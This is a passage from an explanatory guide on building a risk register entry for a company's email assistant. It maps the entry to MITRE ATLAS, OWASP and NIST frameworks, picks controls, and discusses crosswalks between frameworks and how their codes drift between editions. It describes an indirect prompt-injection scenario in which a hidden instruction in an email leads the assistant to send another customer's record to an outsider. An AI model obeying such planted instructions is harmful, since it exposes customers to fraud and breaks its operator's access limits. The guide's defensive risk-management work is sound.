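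- **NIST attack taxonomy:** NISTAML.015, with the wording of the definition, which settles what the company counts as an incident of this kind.
- **NIST AI RMF 1.0:** Map 1.5 for the company's risk tolerance, Map 2.2 for the assistant's limits and connections, and Map 3.5 for the missing human check.

The company has decided under Map 1.5 that no single email may expose another customer's record, so the risk owner can't choose "accept" as the response.

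Other items also fit, including LLM02:2026 and three entries on OWASP's agentic list. The team can record them in the table of links described below, but the entry itself should show only the identifiers that somebody will use. A row with 20 identifiers takes longer to read and does not limit which accounts the assistant can open, even if it looks thorough.

### Step 4: Choose the controls

The entry now describes the risk precisely but doesn't yet list any controls to reduce it. ATLAS and OWASP both suggest mitigations, but a company that already uses a general catalogue of security controls has good reason to choose from that catalogue, because the new controls can then share the company's existing tests and budget. One such catalogue is NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53, which US federal agencies generally use.

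SAFE-AI connects AI threats to that catalogue. Each row of its main table lists a threat, the relevant controls for each of the four system elements, the residual risk and a related ATLAS technique. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect and provide questions for an assessor to ask about them.

The "Sensitive information disclosure" row best fits the email assistant. It covers prompts that make an AI system leak information about other users or from connected data sources. Two controls, AC-04 (information flow enforcement) and AC-06 (least privilege), appear under all four elements. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs.

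A search for AML.T0051 would miss this row, because its related technique is AML.T0048, External Harms. It would also miss a row that mentions prompt attacks but is titled "Insecure deserialization" and lists AML.T0050. The team would have to find both by reading. SAFE-AI also dates from April 2025, before MITRE added many of its techniques for attacking agents. Its copy of the ATLAS matrix lacks the techniques for delivery, collection and data loss, which are three of the five in the assistant's attack chain. The company can still use the report to find controls, but not by looking up identifiers alone.

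*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) builds on the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cybersecurity risk. It covers each outcome from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each angle, it proposes a priority from 1 to 3. The outcome on access permissions, PR.AA-05, has priority 1 for securing AI systems, and the profile recommends granting an AI agent only the permissions its role requires.

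The profile is a preliminary draft, and comments on it closed in January 2026. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026 but does not appear to have released one by early December. Any link to the profile should therefore be labelled "draft".

**NIST's control overlays** should eventually be the closest match. An overlay adapts a set of SP 800-53 controls to a particular use. NIST called the project COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) until 20 October 2026, when it replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and changed the abbreviation to COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the concept paper's example of an agent is an office copilot, fairly similar to the email assistant, that handles small tasks such as creating calendar entries.

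The company has to act before NIST publishes its volume on agents. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. An outline from NIST (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. In October 2026 the project page still offered only the concept paper and the outline. The volume on agents comes last in the planned order, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

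The outline covers predictive AI, but its format is worth copying. Each control has a field listing the attacks it addresses, with identifiers from NIST's attack taxonomy, so a reader can see why the control is there. The identifiers don't carry over, because the outline links AC-06 to NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, which are attacks on predictive systems, and the email assistant's entry needs NISTAML.015. NIST also assumes that an organisation already has SP 800-53's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. A small company without them would have to implement those controls first.

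From these sources, the company can choose four controls:

| Control | What the company does | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | The lookup tool opens only the account that matches the sender's address | Blocks the lookup of another customer's record |
| AC-04, Information Flow Enforcement | The mail tool sends account details only to the address held on that account | Stops a record from reaching an outsider's address |
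| AU-06, Audit Record Review | The company logs each lookup with the email that prompted it, and someone investigates every refused lookup | Shows that someone is trying |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | A filter removes invisible characters and rejects known hostile text | Stops some injections |

AC-06 is the easiest choice, mainly because it directly addresses the weakness in the scenario. SAFE-AI, the Cyber AI Profile and the overlay outline all include it, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the profile's authors work at MITRE and all three draw on the same catalogue.

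AC-04 covers a gap that AC-06 leaves. An outsider can forge a customer's address as the sender, so the lookup tool may open that customer's account. If the hostile email also gives a different reply address, the customer's record still leaks under AC-06 alone. With AC-04, the reply goes to the real customer, who may be puzzled but learns nothing about anyone else. Ordinary program code, not the assistant's prompt, has to enforce both limits.

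SI-10 is the weakest of the four. Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, lists it with AC-6 and AC-3 among the example controls for prompt injection. Maloyan also reports that several layers of defence cut the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%. That is a large improvement, but an outsider can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would have about an 80% chance of at least one success. Kressel and colleagues also warn that an attacker may exploit unknown flaws in a model's logic through carefully checked input. The company should install the filter because it is cheap, but it should plan on the assumption that the filter will fail.

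The company leaves out employee approval of every reply because it would delay each answer and the first two controls already prevent the assistant from giving an outsider somebody else's record. Approval would make more sense for the row about a fraudster's bank details, a risk that neither control prevents.

The team should also record who operates each control. Kressel and colleagues point out that a company using an outside AI service usually shares responsibility for a control with the provider, and has to establish who handles which part. Here the company's own code enforces AC-06 and AC-04. The model's supplier may do some of the filtering under SI-10, so the company should ask what the supplier's filter covers before building its own.

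The residual risks are the hijacked customer mailbox and possibly a disclosure route that nobody has thought of. Kressel and colleagues consider it difficult to find every path by which a complex AI system could disclose information, so they recommend some continuous monitoring, which AU-06 provides.

### Step 5: Name an owner

The term "security team" in the first draft doesn't identify who has to install the four controls. Megas and colleagues recommend making a human responsible for what an AI system does. They add that the people managing AI systems need sufficient authority and budget.

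In this company, the best owner is the head of customer service, here called Helen Marsh. She decided to use the assistant, pays for it and can switch it off. The security team can test the assistant but can't take it away from the department that relies on it. The entry should also name the lead developer, who is responsible for building the controls, under the response. If the developer were listed as a second owner, each owner could reasonably expect the other to act.

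Marsh should agree to the entry before her name goes into it. If she thinks the scenario is unrealistic or the controls are too expensive, the company needs to hear that at the start.

### Step 6: Set a review date and early triggers

To maintain the entry, its owner needs to know when it might have become outdated. A review date alone isn't enough, because the assistant could change the day after a review. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may introduce risks that nobody can predict without making the change and testing the result. For vulnerability scanning, NIST's overlay outline combines scans at regular intervals with scans at deployment and after significant changes to a model.

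The company sets a review every three months and lists the events that require an earlier one:

- The supplier changes the model. The red team resends its test emails.
- The developers give the assistant a new tool, a memory, attachments to read or wider permissions. The team starts again from step 1.
- The log shows a burst of refused lookups, or a customer reports receiving someone else's details. Marsh reviews the entry that day.
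- Someone publishes a successful attack on a similar assistant. The red team tries it.

Each trigger includes an action, because "review the entry" could mean just opening it and changing the date. A new edition of one of the frameworks isn't a trigger because it doesn't change how dangerous the assistant is, although someone does need to check the links.

The entry should also include the first step to take if a leak occurs. For incidents involving AI systems, Megas and colleagues suggest reducing what the model can access, using the logs to find the problem and restoring a stable version. This company's first step is to turn off the account lookup. The assistant can still acknowledge emails while the developers read the log.

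### The finished entry

The table shows the first draft beside the result. The names, dates and costs are invented.

| Field | First draft | Finished entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | None | R-12 |
| System | None | Email assistant, AI-03 |
| Risk description | Prompt injection | Because an outsider hides an instruction in an email and the assistant can open any account and reply unchecked, the assistant sends the outsider another customer's record, which puts that customer at risk of fraud and causes a data breach for the company |
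| Risk category | None | Information security |
| Way in | None | Text of any incoming email (LLM01:2026, AML.T0051.001). No complete fix exists |
| What the assistant can do | None | Opens every account, returns whole records, replies to any address unchecked (LLM03:2026) |
| Definition | None | NIST AI 100-2e2025, NISTAML.015. Excludes accidents and customers' jailbreaks |
| Risk tolerance | None | No single email may expose another customer's record |
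| Likelihood | None | Not yet estimated |
| Impact | None | Not yet estimated |
| Exposure rating | High | Depends on the two estimates |
| Priority | None | Depends on the exposure rating |
| Response type | None | Mitigate |
| Response description | None | AC-06, AC-04, AU-06 and SI-10. The lead developer builds them by 29 January 2027 |
| Response cost | None | 15 days of developers' time |
| Residual risk | None | An attacker controls a customer's mailbox, or finds an unknown route |
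| Risk owner | Security team | Helen Marsh, head of customer service |
| Status | None | Open. Controls not yet in place |
| Next review | None | 4 March 2027, or earlier if a trigger occurs |
| First action in an incident | None | Turn off the account lookup |

The finished entry leaves blank the likelihood and impact that the first draft asserted, so the reader can see that nobody has estimated them. The status also matters, because until the controls are in place, the residual risk is a forecast and the company is running an assistant whose risk exceeds the company's tolerance. Marsh should either restrict the lookup straight away or switch it off until the developers finish the controls.

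A register with 50 rows of this length would be hard to read. The company can keep the template's usual columns in the register and move the permissions, way in, definition and incident action to the risk detail record. For minor risks, it can write only the scenario, owner and response instead of completing all six steps.

### Why the links belong in a separate table

The finished entry shows only a few identifiers, but the company will want to keep all of them. Adding a column to the register for each framework works badly, because R-12 has five ATLAS techniques and the team would have to list them all in one cell. Software can't easily search or update a list stored that way.

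The relationship also runs the other way. AML.T0051.001 belongs to R-12 and to the row about a fraudster's bank details, R-15. If MITRE changed the technique, somebody would have to find and correct each copy. Database designers call this a many-to-many relationship and normally handle it with a separate table, in which each row records one link:

| Entry | Framework | Edition | Identifier | Date checked |
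|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-12 | MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 | AML.T0051.001 | 4 December 2026 |
| R-12 | MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 | AML.T0053 | 4 December 2026 |
| R-12 | OWASP LLM Top 10 | 2026 | LLM01 | 4 December 2026 |
| R-12 | OWASP LLM Top 10 | 2026 | LLM03 | 4 December 2026 |
| R-12 | NIST AI 100-2 | 2025 | NISTAML.015 | 4 December 2026 |
| R-12 | NIST AI RMF | 1.0 | Map 1.5 | 4 December 2026 |
| R-12 | NIST SP 800-53 | 5.2.0 | AC-06 | 4 December 2026 |
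| R-15 | MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 | AML.T0051.001 | 4 December 2026 |

This extract has eight rows but covers only two risks. The ATLAS release should be the one the company consulted. A search for AML.T0051.001 now finds both scenarios, and a search for R-12 finds all its links.

The edition column matters most for OWASP. Maloyan's thesis uses the 2023 numbering, in which LLM03 is Training Data Poisoning. The draft by Megas and colleagues repeatedly cites "LLM03 Supply Chain" without a year. In the 2026 edition, LLM03 is Excessive Agency. The two documents came out less than a year apart, so a company that copied "LLM03" from both could link a question about permissions to advice on training data or suppliers.

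Different spellings of control IDs cause a smaller problem of the same kind. The least privilege control is AC-6 in Maloyan, AC-06 in NIST's outline and AC-06-00 in SAFE-AI's table, so a simple search for one form may miss the others. The company should choose one form and convert the rest as it enters them.

The date records when a person last confirmed that the link made sense, so it shouldn't change just because a script has run. A script can check that an identifier still exists, but someone has to read the item to know whether it still describes what happens in R-12.

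### Passing the entry up to executives

R-12 is now useful to the people who run the assistant, but executives won't read it among hundreds of technical rows. Witte's October 2026 draft, SP 800-221r1, covers the next stage, merging registers into the enterprise's risk profile. NIST describes this as "aggregating and normalizing" risk information, which means combining entries and putting them on a common scale.

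R-12 might pass through three levels:

| Level | What the row describes | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service register | An outsider's email makes the assistant disclose a customer's record | R-12 alone |
| Technology register | AI systems disclose customer data | R-12, the mix-up between customers with the same name, and similar rows from other departments |
| Enterprise register | The company suffers a breach of customer data | The row above, stolen laptops and letters sent to the wrong address |

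The draft allows more than one way to quantify risk, both within a field such as cybersecurity and across fields. This is practical because the security team may have test results while the legal team has only a range of possible fines. But somebody has to convert the figures before adding them up, and the conversion can hide how uncertain they were.

The combined row is easier to compare with other risks, but it omits the cause and therefore the remedy. An executive who reads "breach of customer data" can't see that 15 days of developers' time would remove most of one part of that risk. They would naturally respond with a broad programme, such as training for all employees, which would not change the assistant's permissions.

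Combining rows can also hide a breach of the company's tolerance. R-12 exceeds the limit today, but if the technology register averages it with the entries for five well-controlled systems, the result may look acceptable.

Shared causes are harder to notice. Suppose three departments each run an assistant on the same supplier's model, and each estimates a 10% chance of a breach in a year. If the risks were independent, the chance of all three breaches happening in the same year would be 0.1%. If they all depended on one flaw in the shared model, it could be as high as 10%. The expected number of breaches is 0.3 a year in both cases, so multiplying likelihood by impact and adding the results gives the same total. Executives who see only that total can't tell whether the breaches are likely to happen separately or together.

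The enterprise register can also count one loss twice if customer service and the security team both submit R-12 under different names. The people who combine the registers can spot duplicates more easily if they check the system's inventory number and the definition field.

The company can keep most of this information by making three short additions to the combined row: the IDs of the entries beneath it, the name of any supplier or component they share, and a flag if any entry exceeds its tolerance. An executive who wants the reason for a rating can then trace it to R-12 and to Helen Marsh. The IDs would also help with staffing. NIST says the revised draft covers using the register for workforce decisions, and a row that reads only "breach of customer data" wouldn't show that the company has nobody who knows how to test a language model.

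The executives' decisions have to get back to the register by the same route. If they refuse to pay for the controls, Marsh can't leave "mitigate" in the response column. The company's risk tolerance rules out "accept", so she would have to remove the assistant's account lookup and change the response to "avoid".

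## Whether the links between frameworks hold, and for how long

The company has linked R-12, its entry for the hostile email, to items in ATLAS, the OWASP list and several NIST publications. It worked out those links itself, but it could have copied many of them from a crosswalk, a published table of links, called mappings, between frameworks. Security specialists disagree about how far to trust these tables, and even a correct one goes out of date.

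### The case for crosswalks and the case against

Suppose the red team's test email works and the assistant discloses a dummy customer's record. With a crosswalk, the team can tag the finding once, as AML.T0086 (exfiltration through an agent's tools), and nobody has to translate it again for another framework. A developer follows the link to OWASP's advice on excessive agency, an analyst looks for detection rules with the same tag, and an auditor files the result under Measure 2.7.

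Supporters have built tools for this purpose. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* has separate starting points for developers, red teamers, auditors and other roles. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)* is an open set of rules for detecting threats to AI agents, with links to ATLAS, both OWASP lists and the AI RMF. *AI Risk Atlas*, IBM's catalogue of AI risks (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), notes that links also help organisations that want to adopt a new taxonomy but have already sorted their assets under an old one.

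Linking the frameworks can't fill a gap that they all share. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, reviewed the NIST, MITRE and OWASP frameworks and found valuable guidance but significant gaps. The online guide *Framework Mapping and Comparison* therefore goes too far in promising "a complete picture" from using OWASP, ATLAS and the AI RMF together.

Sceptics object that crosswalks join unlike things. An ATLAS technique is something an attacker does, an OWASP entry is often a fault in an application, and an AI RMF subcategory is an outcome for an organisation to reach. TheArtOfService's *MITRE ATT&CK vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, an automated comparison, shows how badly this can go wrong. It treats ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks, as a list of "controls". It reports "12% coverage" because one of the eight items it analysed has a direct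 link, although the same page also counts four mapped controls. Eight items are too few for a useful percentage, since the enterprise part of ATT&CK alone had 222 techniques and 44 mitigations in April 2026, according to MITRE.

The other objection is that a table can suggest protection that doesn't exist. Guilherme Junior's page has a grid of 20 frameworks against three OWASP lists, with a tick in all 60 cells. Each tick means somebody has written a mapping, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that following the framework deals with the risks. The project's web app offers to score a company's coverage in 60 seconds from the frameworks the company selects. The invented company could honestly select NIST's Cybersecurity Framework while its assistant still opened every account. Users can upload results from testing tools as a check, which partly answers the objection.

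Research on ATT&CK supports the sceptics. CTID, the MITRE centre mentioned earlier, studied 144 Sigma analytics, which are shareable rules for spotting attacks in logs. It found that the depth or quality of detection can't be judged from their ATT&CK mappings alone. Two rules can have the same tag even if one catches most versions of an attack and the other catches only one.

This is a good reason not to use links as a measure of protection, but they can still be used to find advice, which is all the developer and the analyst were doing. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide, estimates that about 70% of ATLAS mitigations map to existing security controls. The company could reasonably conclude that it can reuse much of its existing work, but not that it is 70% protected.

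### Five kinds of link

Much of the trouble comes from tables that pair two identifiers without stating how they relate. NIST's 2024 report on mapping, IR 8477, describes several ways to record a link. The simplest, a concept crosswalk, records only that a relationship exists. A set theory mapping records whether one item equals, contains, falls within or overlaps the other. A supportive mapping records that one item helps to achieve another.

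The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is a file format for recording such links. Each row names two items, the relation between them and the justification for the link, and can include a confidence level and the version of each source. The usual relations are exact, close, broad, narrow and related. Bagehorn and colleagues keep their links between taxonomies in SSSOM files.

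The table applies the five kinds to prompt injection.

| Kind of link | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, or nearly | AML.T0051.001 and NISTAML.015 | Both cover hostile instructions in material that the model reads |
| Broader | LLM01:2026 is broader than AML.T0051 | OWASP also includes accidents |
| Narrower | NISTAML.015 is narrower than LLM01:2026 | NIST's item excludes attacks by the system's own user |
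| Overlapping | AML.T0051.001 and LLM02:2026 (Sensitive Information Disclosure) | The hostile email fits both, but some injections disclose nothing and some disclosures involve no injection |
| Supporting | A test for AML.T0051.001 supports Measure 2.7 | The test result helps the company evaluate the assistant's security |

Equality between two entries is the hardest link to justify. ATLAS has a separate sub-technique for triggered injections, AML.T0051.002, while NIST would still use NISTAML.015 when the instruction is hidden in an email. The pair in the table is therefore a close enough match for finding advice, but not exact enough for adding up two departments' incident counts.

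Readers can easily confuse which of two linked entries is broader. In SSSOM, a "broad match" from AML.T0051 to LLM01 means that LLM01 is the broader of the two. Someone who reads it in reverse would conclude that every event under LLM01, including a customer's honest mistake, is an attack. OWASP has published a two-way crosswalk between its Agentic Top 10 and the requirements of another standard, AIUC-1.

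A supporting link is the easiest kind to read too much into. For example, one test with hostile emails contributes to Measure 2.7 but doesn't complete the evaluation, because the assistant could have other security problems.

Following one link after another is also unsafe. In a separate scenario in the company's register, a contractor reads customer records in the assistant's logs. That scenario links to LLM02, which overlaps with AML.T0051.001. Software that followed both links would recommend sending test emails, but the remedy is to keep customer records out of the logs. The company can prevent this by adding a "link type" column to its link table and letting software automatically follow only equal or narrower links.

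### Comparing ATLAS incidents with the OWASP list

While the examples above compare definitions, *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compares incidents, checking 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10. It uses directed content analysis, in which researchers read each text and record which categories it fits from a set fixed in advance. Anything that fits none of them shows what the categories leave out.

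They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three types of gap. One consists of OWASP categories that are underrepresented in ATLAS. A category may be underrepresented because attackers seldom exploit the weakness, or because ATLAS wouldn't record such events however often they happened. The second reason probably applies to OWASP's Misinformation entry, since a model can give a wrong payment deadline without any attacker being involved.

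Another type involves vulnerabilities specific to one modality, or kind of input, such as text, images or sound. ATLAS covers AI of every kind, including face recognition systems, while the OWASP list covers applications built on language models. An altered photograph that fools a face recognition system therefore does not fit naturally into the OWASP list.

The remaining type is preparation by the adversary. An attacker who reads research papers to learn which model the company uses is carrying out an ATLAS technique, but the email assistant has no fault for a developer to fix. For all three types, the right entry in a link table is "no equivalent", because a forced link would send someone to irrelevant advice.

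Reading incidents is a stronger test than matching definitions, because an incident includes details that a definition omits. But ATLAS's case studies aren't a representative sample of attacks, so the alignment could be better or worse among attacks that nobody reported. The OWASP categories probably came from the 2025 edition, since the new one came out only in August 2026. And even if two frameworks align well, a table of links between them may not help anyone.

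### How five crosswalks treat injection and agency

R-12 depends on two ideas, prompt injection and excessive agency. Five published crosswalks handle them differently.

OWASP includes one crosswalk in the 2026 LLM Top 10 itself, as Appendix A. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, the appendix links every entry to frameworks including ATLAS, ATT&CK, the AI RMF and NIST's Generative AI Profile. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* counts nine outside frameworks and taxonomies.

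OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), a separate and much larger resource, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. It developed from the project that Guilherme Junior leads. Version 2.0.0 of that project had 41 vulnerabilities from three lists and used the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10.

The Deployer AI Risk Register is an open catalogue of 82 risks for organisations that deploy AI. *Open-source AI security risk register mapped to MITRE ATLAS*, a Reddit post by the register's developer, Typical-Look-13310, describes 61 security sub-risks mapped to ATLAS, with links to both OWASP lists and NIST's attack taxonomy. Despite its name, the catalogue is not a company's own risk register, and neither are the four frameworks.

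The other two are academic. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, links 11 types of attack to ATLAS and to NIST's taxonomy. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool for analysing threats to applications that use language models, and links ATLAS techniques to the 2023 edition of the OWASP list.

| Crosswalk | Prompt injection | Excessive agency |
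|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Appendix A | Own entry, LLM01:2026 | Own entry, LLM03:2026 |
| OWASP's industry crosswalk, version 2.0.0 | Own entry, LLM01:2025 | Own entry, LLM06:2025 |
| Deployer AI Risk Register | Named in its security family | Closest match is "agent/tool misuse" |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Four ATLAS techniques and six NIST identifiers | No row |
| Jedrzejewski and colleagues | Direct and indirect injection, linked to LLM01 | No row |

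The widest disagreement about prompt injection is over which other attacks belong with it. Kiribuchi and colleagues include jailbreaks (AML.T0054), extraction of the system prompt (AML.T0056) and planting hostile text in the documents a model searches (AML.T0070). They also link it to NISTAML.018, which covers attacks by the system's own user. If the company copied all of these links into R-12, they would contradict that entry's definition field, which excludes jailbreaks by customers.

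The tables differ in where they place extraction of the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Kiribuchi and colleagues put it under prompt injection, while Jedrzejewski and colleagues link it to Insecure Output Handling. In OWASP's current list it belongs under Hidden Context Exposure. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, another online guide, groups System Prompt Leakage with prompt injection under "Prompt and Input Manipulation", and adds a confidence note to its links. Each choice is defensible, because the attacker often uses an injection, receives the result through the model's output, and obtains hidden text. But a company that used two of these tables could file the same event in two places.

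Kiribuchi and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to NIST. They object that NISTAML.015 (Indirect Prompt Injection) and NISTAML.027 (Misaligned Outputs) describe identical attacks with different objectives, and that model poisoning has three identifiers. They therefore group attacks by technical method alone. This gives a simpler list to a red team, which sends much the same email whatever the attacker's objective. A register still needs to record the objective, because that distinguishes R-12 from R-15, the row about a fraudster's bank details.

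The missing rows for excessive agency matter more for R-12. Both academic tables start from attacks, and a login with too many permissions isn't an attack. Jedrzejewski and colleagues define excessive agency in their text, but their table links no ATLAS technique to it. A company that built R-12 from the table by Kiribuchi and colleagues would have ten identifiers for prompt injection, but it would also need the OWASP list, because a developer couldn't use any of them to find the permission that lets the assistant open every account.

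### Eight OWASP codes with new meanings

A correct link can become wrong without anyone editing it. Respan traces each risk through the three editions of the LLM Top 10. The table below rearranges that information by code, because a code is usually what people find in an old document.

| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
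| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
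| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Eight of the ten OWASP codes changed meaning between 2025 and 2026, and only LLM01 has kept the same name throughout. OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so an entry's code changes whenever its rank does.

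The resulting errors are hard to notice because every old code still exists. A script that checks whether "LLM06" is a valid identifier will accept it. If R-12 had an undated link to LLM06 from 2025, a developer who looked it up today would read about spending limits instead of permissions.

Guilherme Junior's page, for example, tags the stages of a simulated attack with OWASP codes but no years. It tags "Trigger Execution" with LLM06 and "Reconnaissance" with LLM07, which make sense as Excessive Agency and System Prompt Leakage. Under the current numbering, they would be Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation.

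The table by Jedrzejewski and colleagues links the ATLAS technique LLM Plugin Compromise to OWASP's LLM07, Insecure Plugin Design, but both have since changed. MITRE renamed the technique AI Agent Tool Invocation. In 2025, OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design as a separate entry and divided its content between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool is allowed to do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. A script cannot choose between those two entries, because the choice depends on what is wrong with the particular tool.

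By contrast, Bagehorn and colleagues include the edition of the OWASP list in their example. Their page on hallucination links to "LLM09: Overreliance" in version 1.1, so a reader can tell that this isn't the current LLM09 and can trace it to Misinformation, now LLM07.

People can also introduce new errors by copying codes from secondary sources. In a Cyber Security News table of the 2026 entries, seven of the ten codes are wrong. For instance, the table lists LLM10 as Unbounded Consumption, although the article correctly reports that Improper Output Handling fell to tenth place. The company should copy codes only from OWASP's own document.

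### ATLAS after the move to monthly releases

ATLAS identifiers are fairly stable, but the rest of the catalogue changes quickly. MITRE lists updates in 18 months between June 2021 and October 2025, or about one every three months. Cunningham and Dotter announced the change to monthly releases in May 2026, after a phase of work that helped add or revise material across the catalogue.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
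|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | about 101 | about 70 | 35 | 57 |

The September figures come from MITRE, the November figures from Vectra AI, and the May figures from the CyberDefenders and EC-Council guides cited earlier. The number of techniques grew by about half in eight months.

When a framework adds entries, an older link can stay valid but no longer be the closest match. MITRE added Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) in September 2025. A company that wrote R-12 a month earlier would have had to link its last step to a more general entry. That link might still be valid today, so a check of existing identifiers would pass it without showing that a better match now exists.

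The modification dates in the ATLAS data file are of limited help in finding important changes. In the July file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the first seven techniques and sub-techniques all have the modification date 27 May 2026, which suggests that MITRE changed many records at once. A script that flagged every record with a new date could therefore list many trivial changes. It is better to compare the old and new text of the few techniques in the register.

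The framework a link points to can also change. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two. The July ATLAS data file still links its single Defense Evasion tactic to the old ATT&CK identifier, TA0005. This link is out of date even though MITRE runs both catalogues, so links between different publishers' frameworks can certainly go out of date too.

OWASP's Appendix A is in a similar position. OWASP published it on 3 August 2026, ten weeks before MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October. The appendix therefore can't include the AI-focused techniques that version 20 added.

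Large crosswalks are the most exposed to changes in the frameworks. If OWASP links each of its 51 vulnerabilities to at least one control in each of the 25 frameworks, it has at least 1,275 links to maintain. Guilherme Junior's project uses software to check its sources every week, which should catch new editions quickly, but somebody still has to review the affected links.

### Moving links to a new edition

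MITRE has tools that could serve as a model for keeping links current. MITRE CTID's *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025) explains that people usually build tools around whichever version of ATT&CK is current, so the tools' data goes stale as new versions come out. The centre's own tools show exactly what changed between versions. A company can apply the same approach to its link table in six steps:

1. **Add the edition to every old link.** If it is missing, the item's name may reveal it. "LLM06 Excessive Agency" can only be from 2025. Mark any guesses.
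2. **Find out what changed.** For OWASP, use a table like the one above. For ATLAS, compare the wording of each linked technique in the old and new data files.
3. **Convert items that only changed number.** Write the new codes in a new column, leaving the old column alone.
4. **Reread items that changed in scope, split or merged.** Somebody who knows the system should compare the new text with the risk scenario.
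5. **Search the new items for better matches.** This is the only step that finds techniques like AML.T0086.
6. **Keep the old links and give them an end date.** An audit report from 2025 that cites LLM06 will then still make sense.

The new column in step 3 prevents find-and-replace errors. If someone changes LLM06 to LLM03 and then LLM03 to LLM04, the links to Excessive Agency become links to Supply Chain. No order of replacements avoids this, because five of the codes form a loop: 06 becomes 03, 03 becomes 04, 04 becomes 05, 05 becomes 10, and 10 becomes 06. The other three codes that moved (07, 08 and 09) form a second loop.

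The table shows how three old links would move.

| Old link | New link | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | LLM03:2026 | A script can convert it |
| LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | LLM01:2026 | A person checks it, because the entry now includes images and audio. R-12 is unaffected, since the assistant doesn't open attachments |
| LLM07:2023 Insecure Plugin Design | LLM03:2026, LLM04:2026 or both | A person decides whether the tool's permissions or its source is the problem |

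The company should migrate its OWASP links once for each new edition. Checking every monthly ATLAS release would be a lot of work for little benefit, so the company can check ATLAS during the register's three-monthly review. The same steps will apply if NIST finalises SP 2400-102e2026, the draft successor to its attack taxonomy.

If the team rereads a framework during a migration and finds a risk it had missed, that risk should go through the normal steps for a new entry. R-12's likelihood, owner and controls stay as they are.

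### What evidence would settle the dispute

Ogbanufe and Agrawal measured how well two frameworks align, and MITRE CTID showed that mappings are poor evidence of good detection. Neither compared teams with a crosswalk to teams without one, which is the comparison the two sides disagree about.

An experiment could test whether a crosswalk between the frameworks helps development teams secure an AI system. Researchers would give 40 teams the same description of an email assistant and the same number of hours to secure it. All the teams would get the four frameworks, but only half would also get a crosswalk. The researchers would count the relevant controls each team found, ask each team how well protected it thought the assistant was, and then attack every version with the same set of hostile emails.

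Fewer successful attacks against the teams with the crosswalk would be evidence that it helps. If those teams reported better protection but suffered just as many successful attacks, the sceptics would be right that crosswalks create false confidence. Adding a third group with a crosswalk that labels each link by type would test whether the extra detail is worth the work.

A cheaper study would test whether people agree on the links. Two specialists could separately judge the same 100 pairs of items as linked or not linked. If each found 20 links and ten of those were the same, they would agree on 80 of the 100 pairs, but 70 of those agreements would be pairs that both left unlinked. They would agree on only ten of the 30 links that either of them proposed. Because most pairs are unrelated, a study should report agreement on the proposed links rather than on all pairs.

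Researchers could also measure how long links last by checking a random sample of links from a year-old crosswalk against the current editions. The proportion that were no longer correct would show a company how much upkeep to expect. For the OWASP codes alone, a table from July 2026 that omitted the year would already be wrong for eight entries out of ten.

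## How to estimate likelihood and impact

R-12, the entry for the hostile email, still has no likelihood or impact. Map 5.1 of the AI RMF covers estimating both but gives no values, and the maturity labels in ATLAS describe the evidence for a technique, not how often attackers use it. The company therefore has to make its own estimates. Security specialists disagree about whether to base likelihood on expert judgement, counts of past incidents or tests of the system.

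### Judgement, counts and tests

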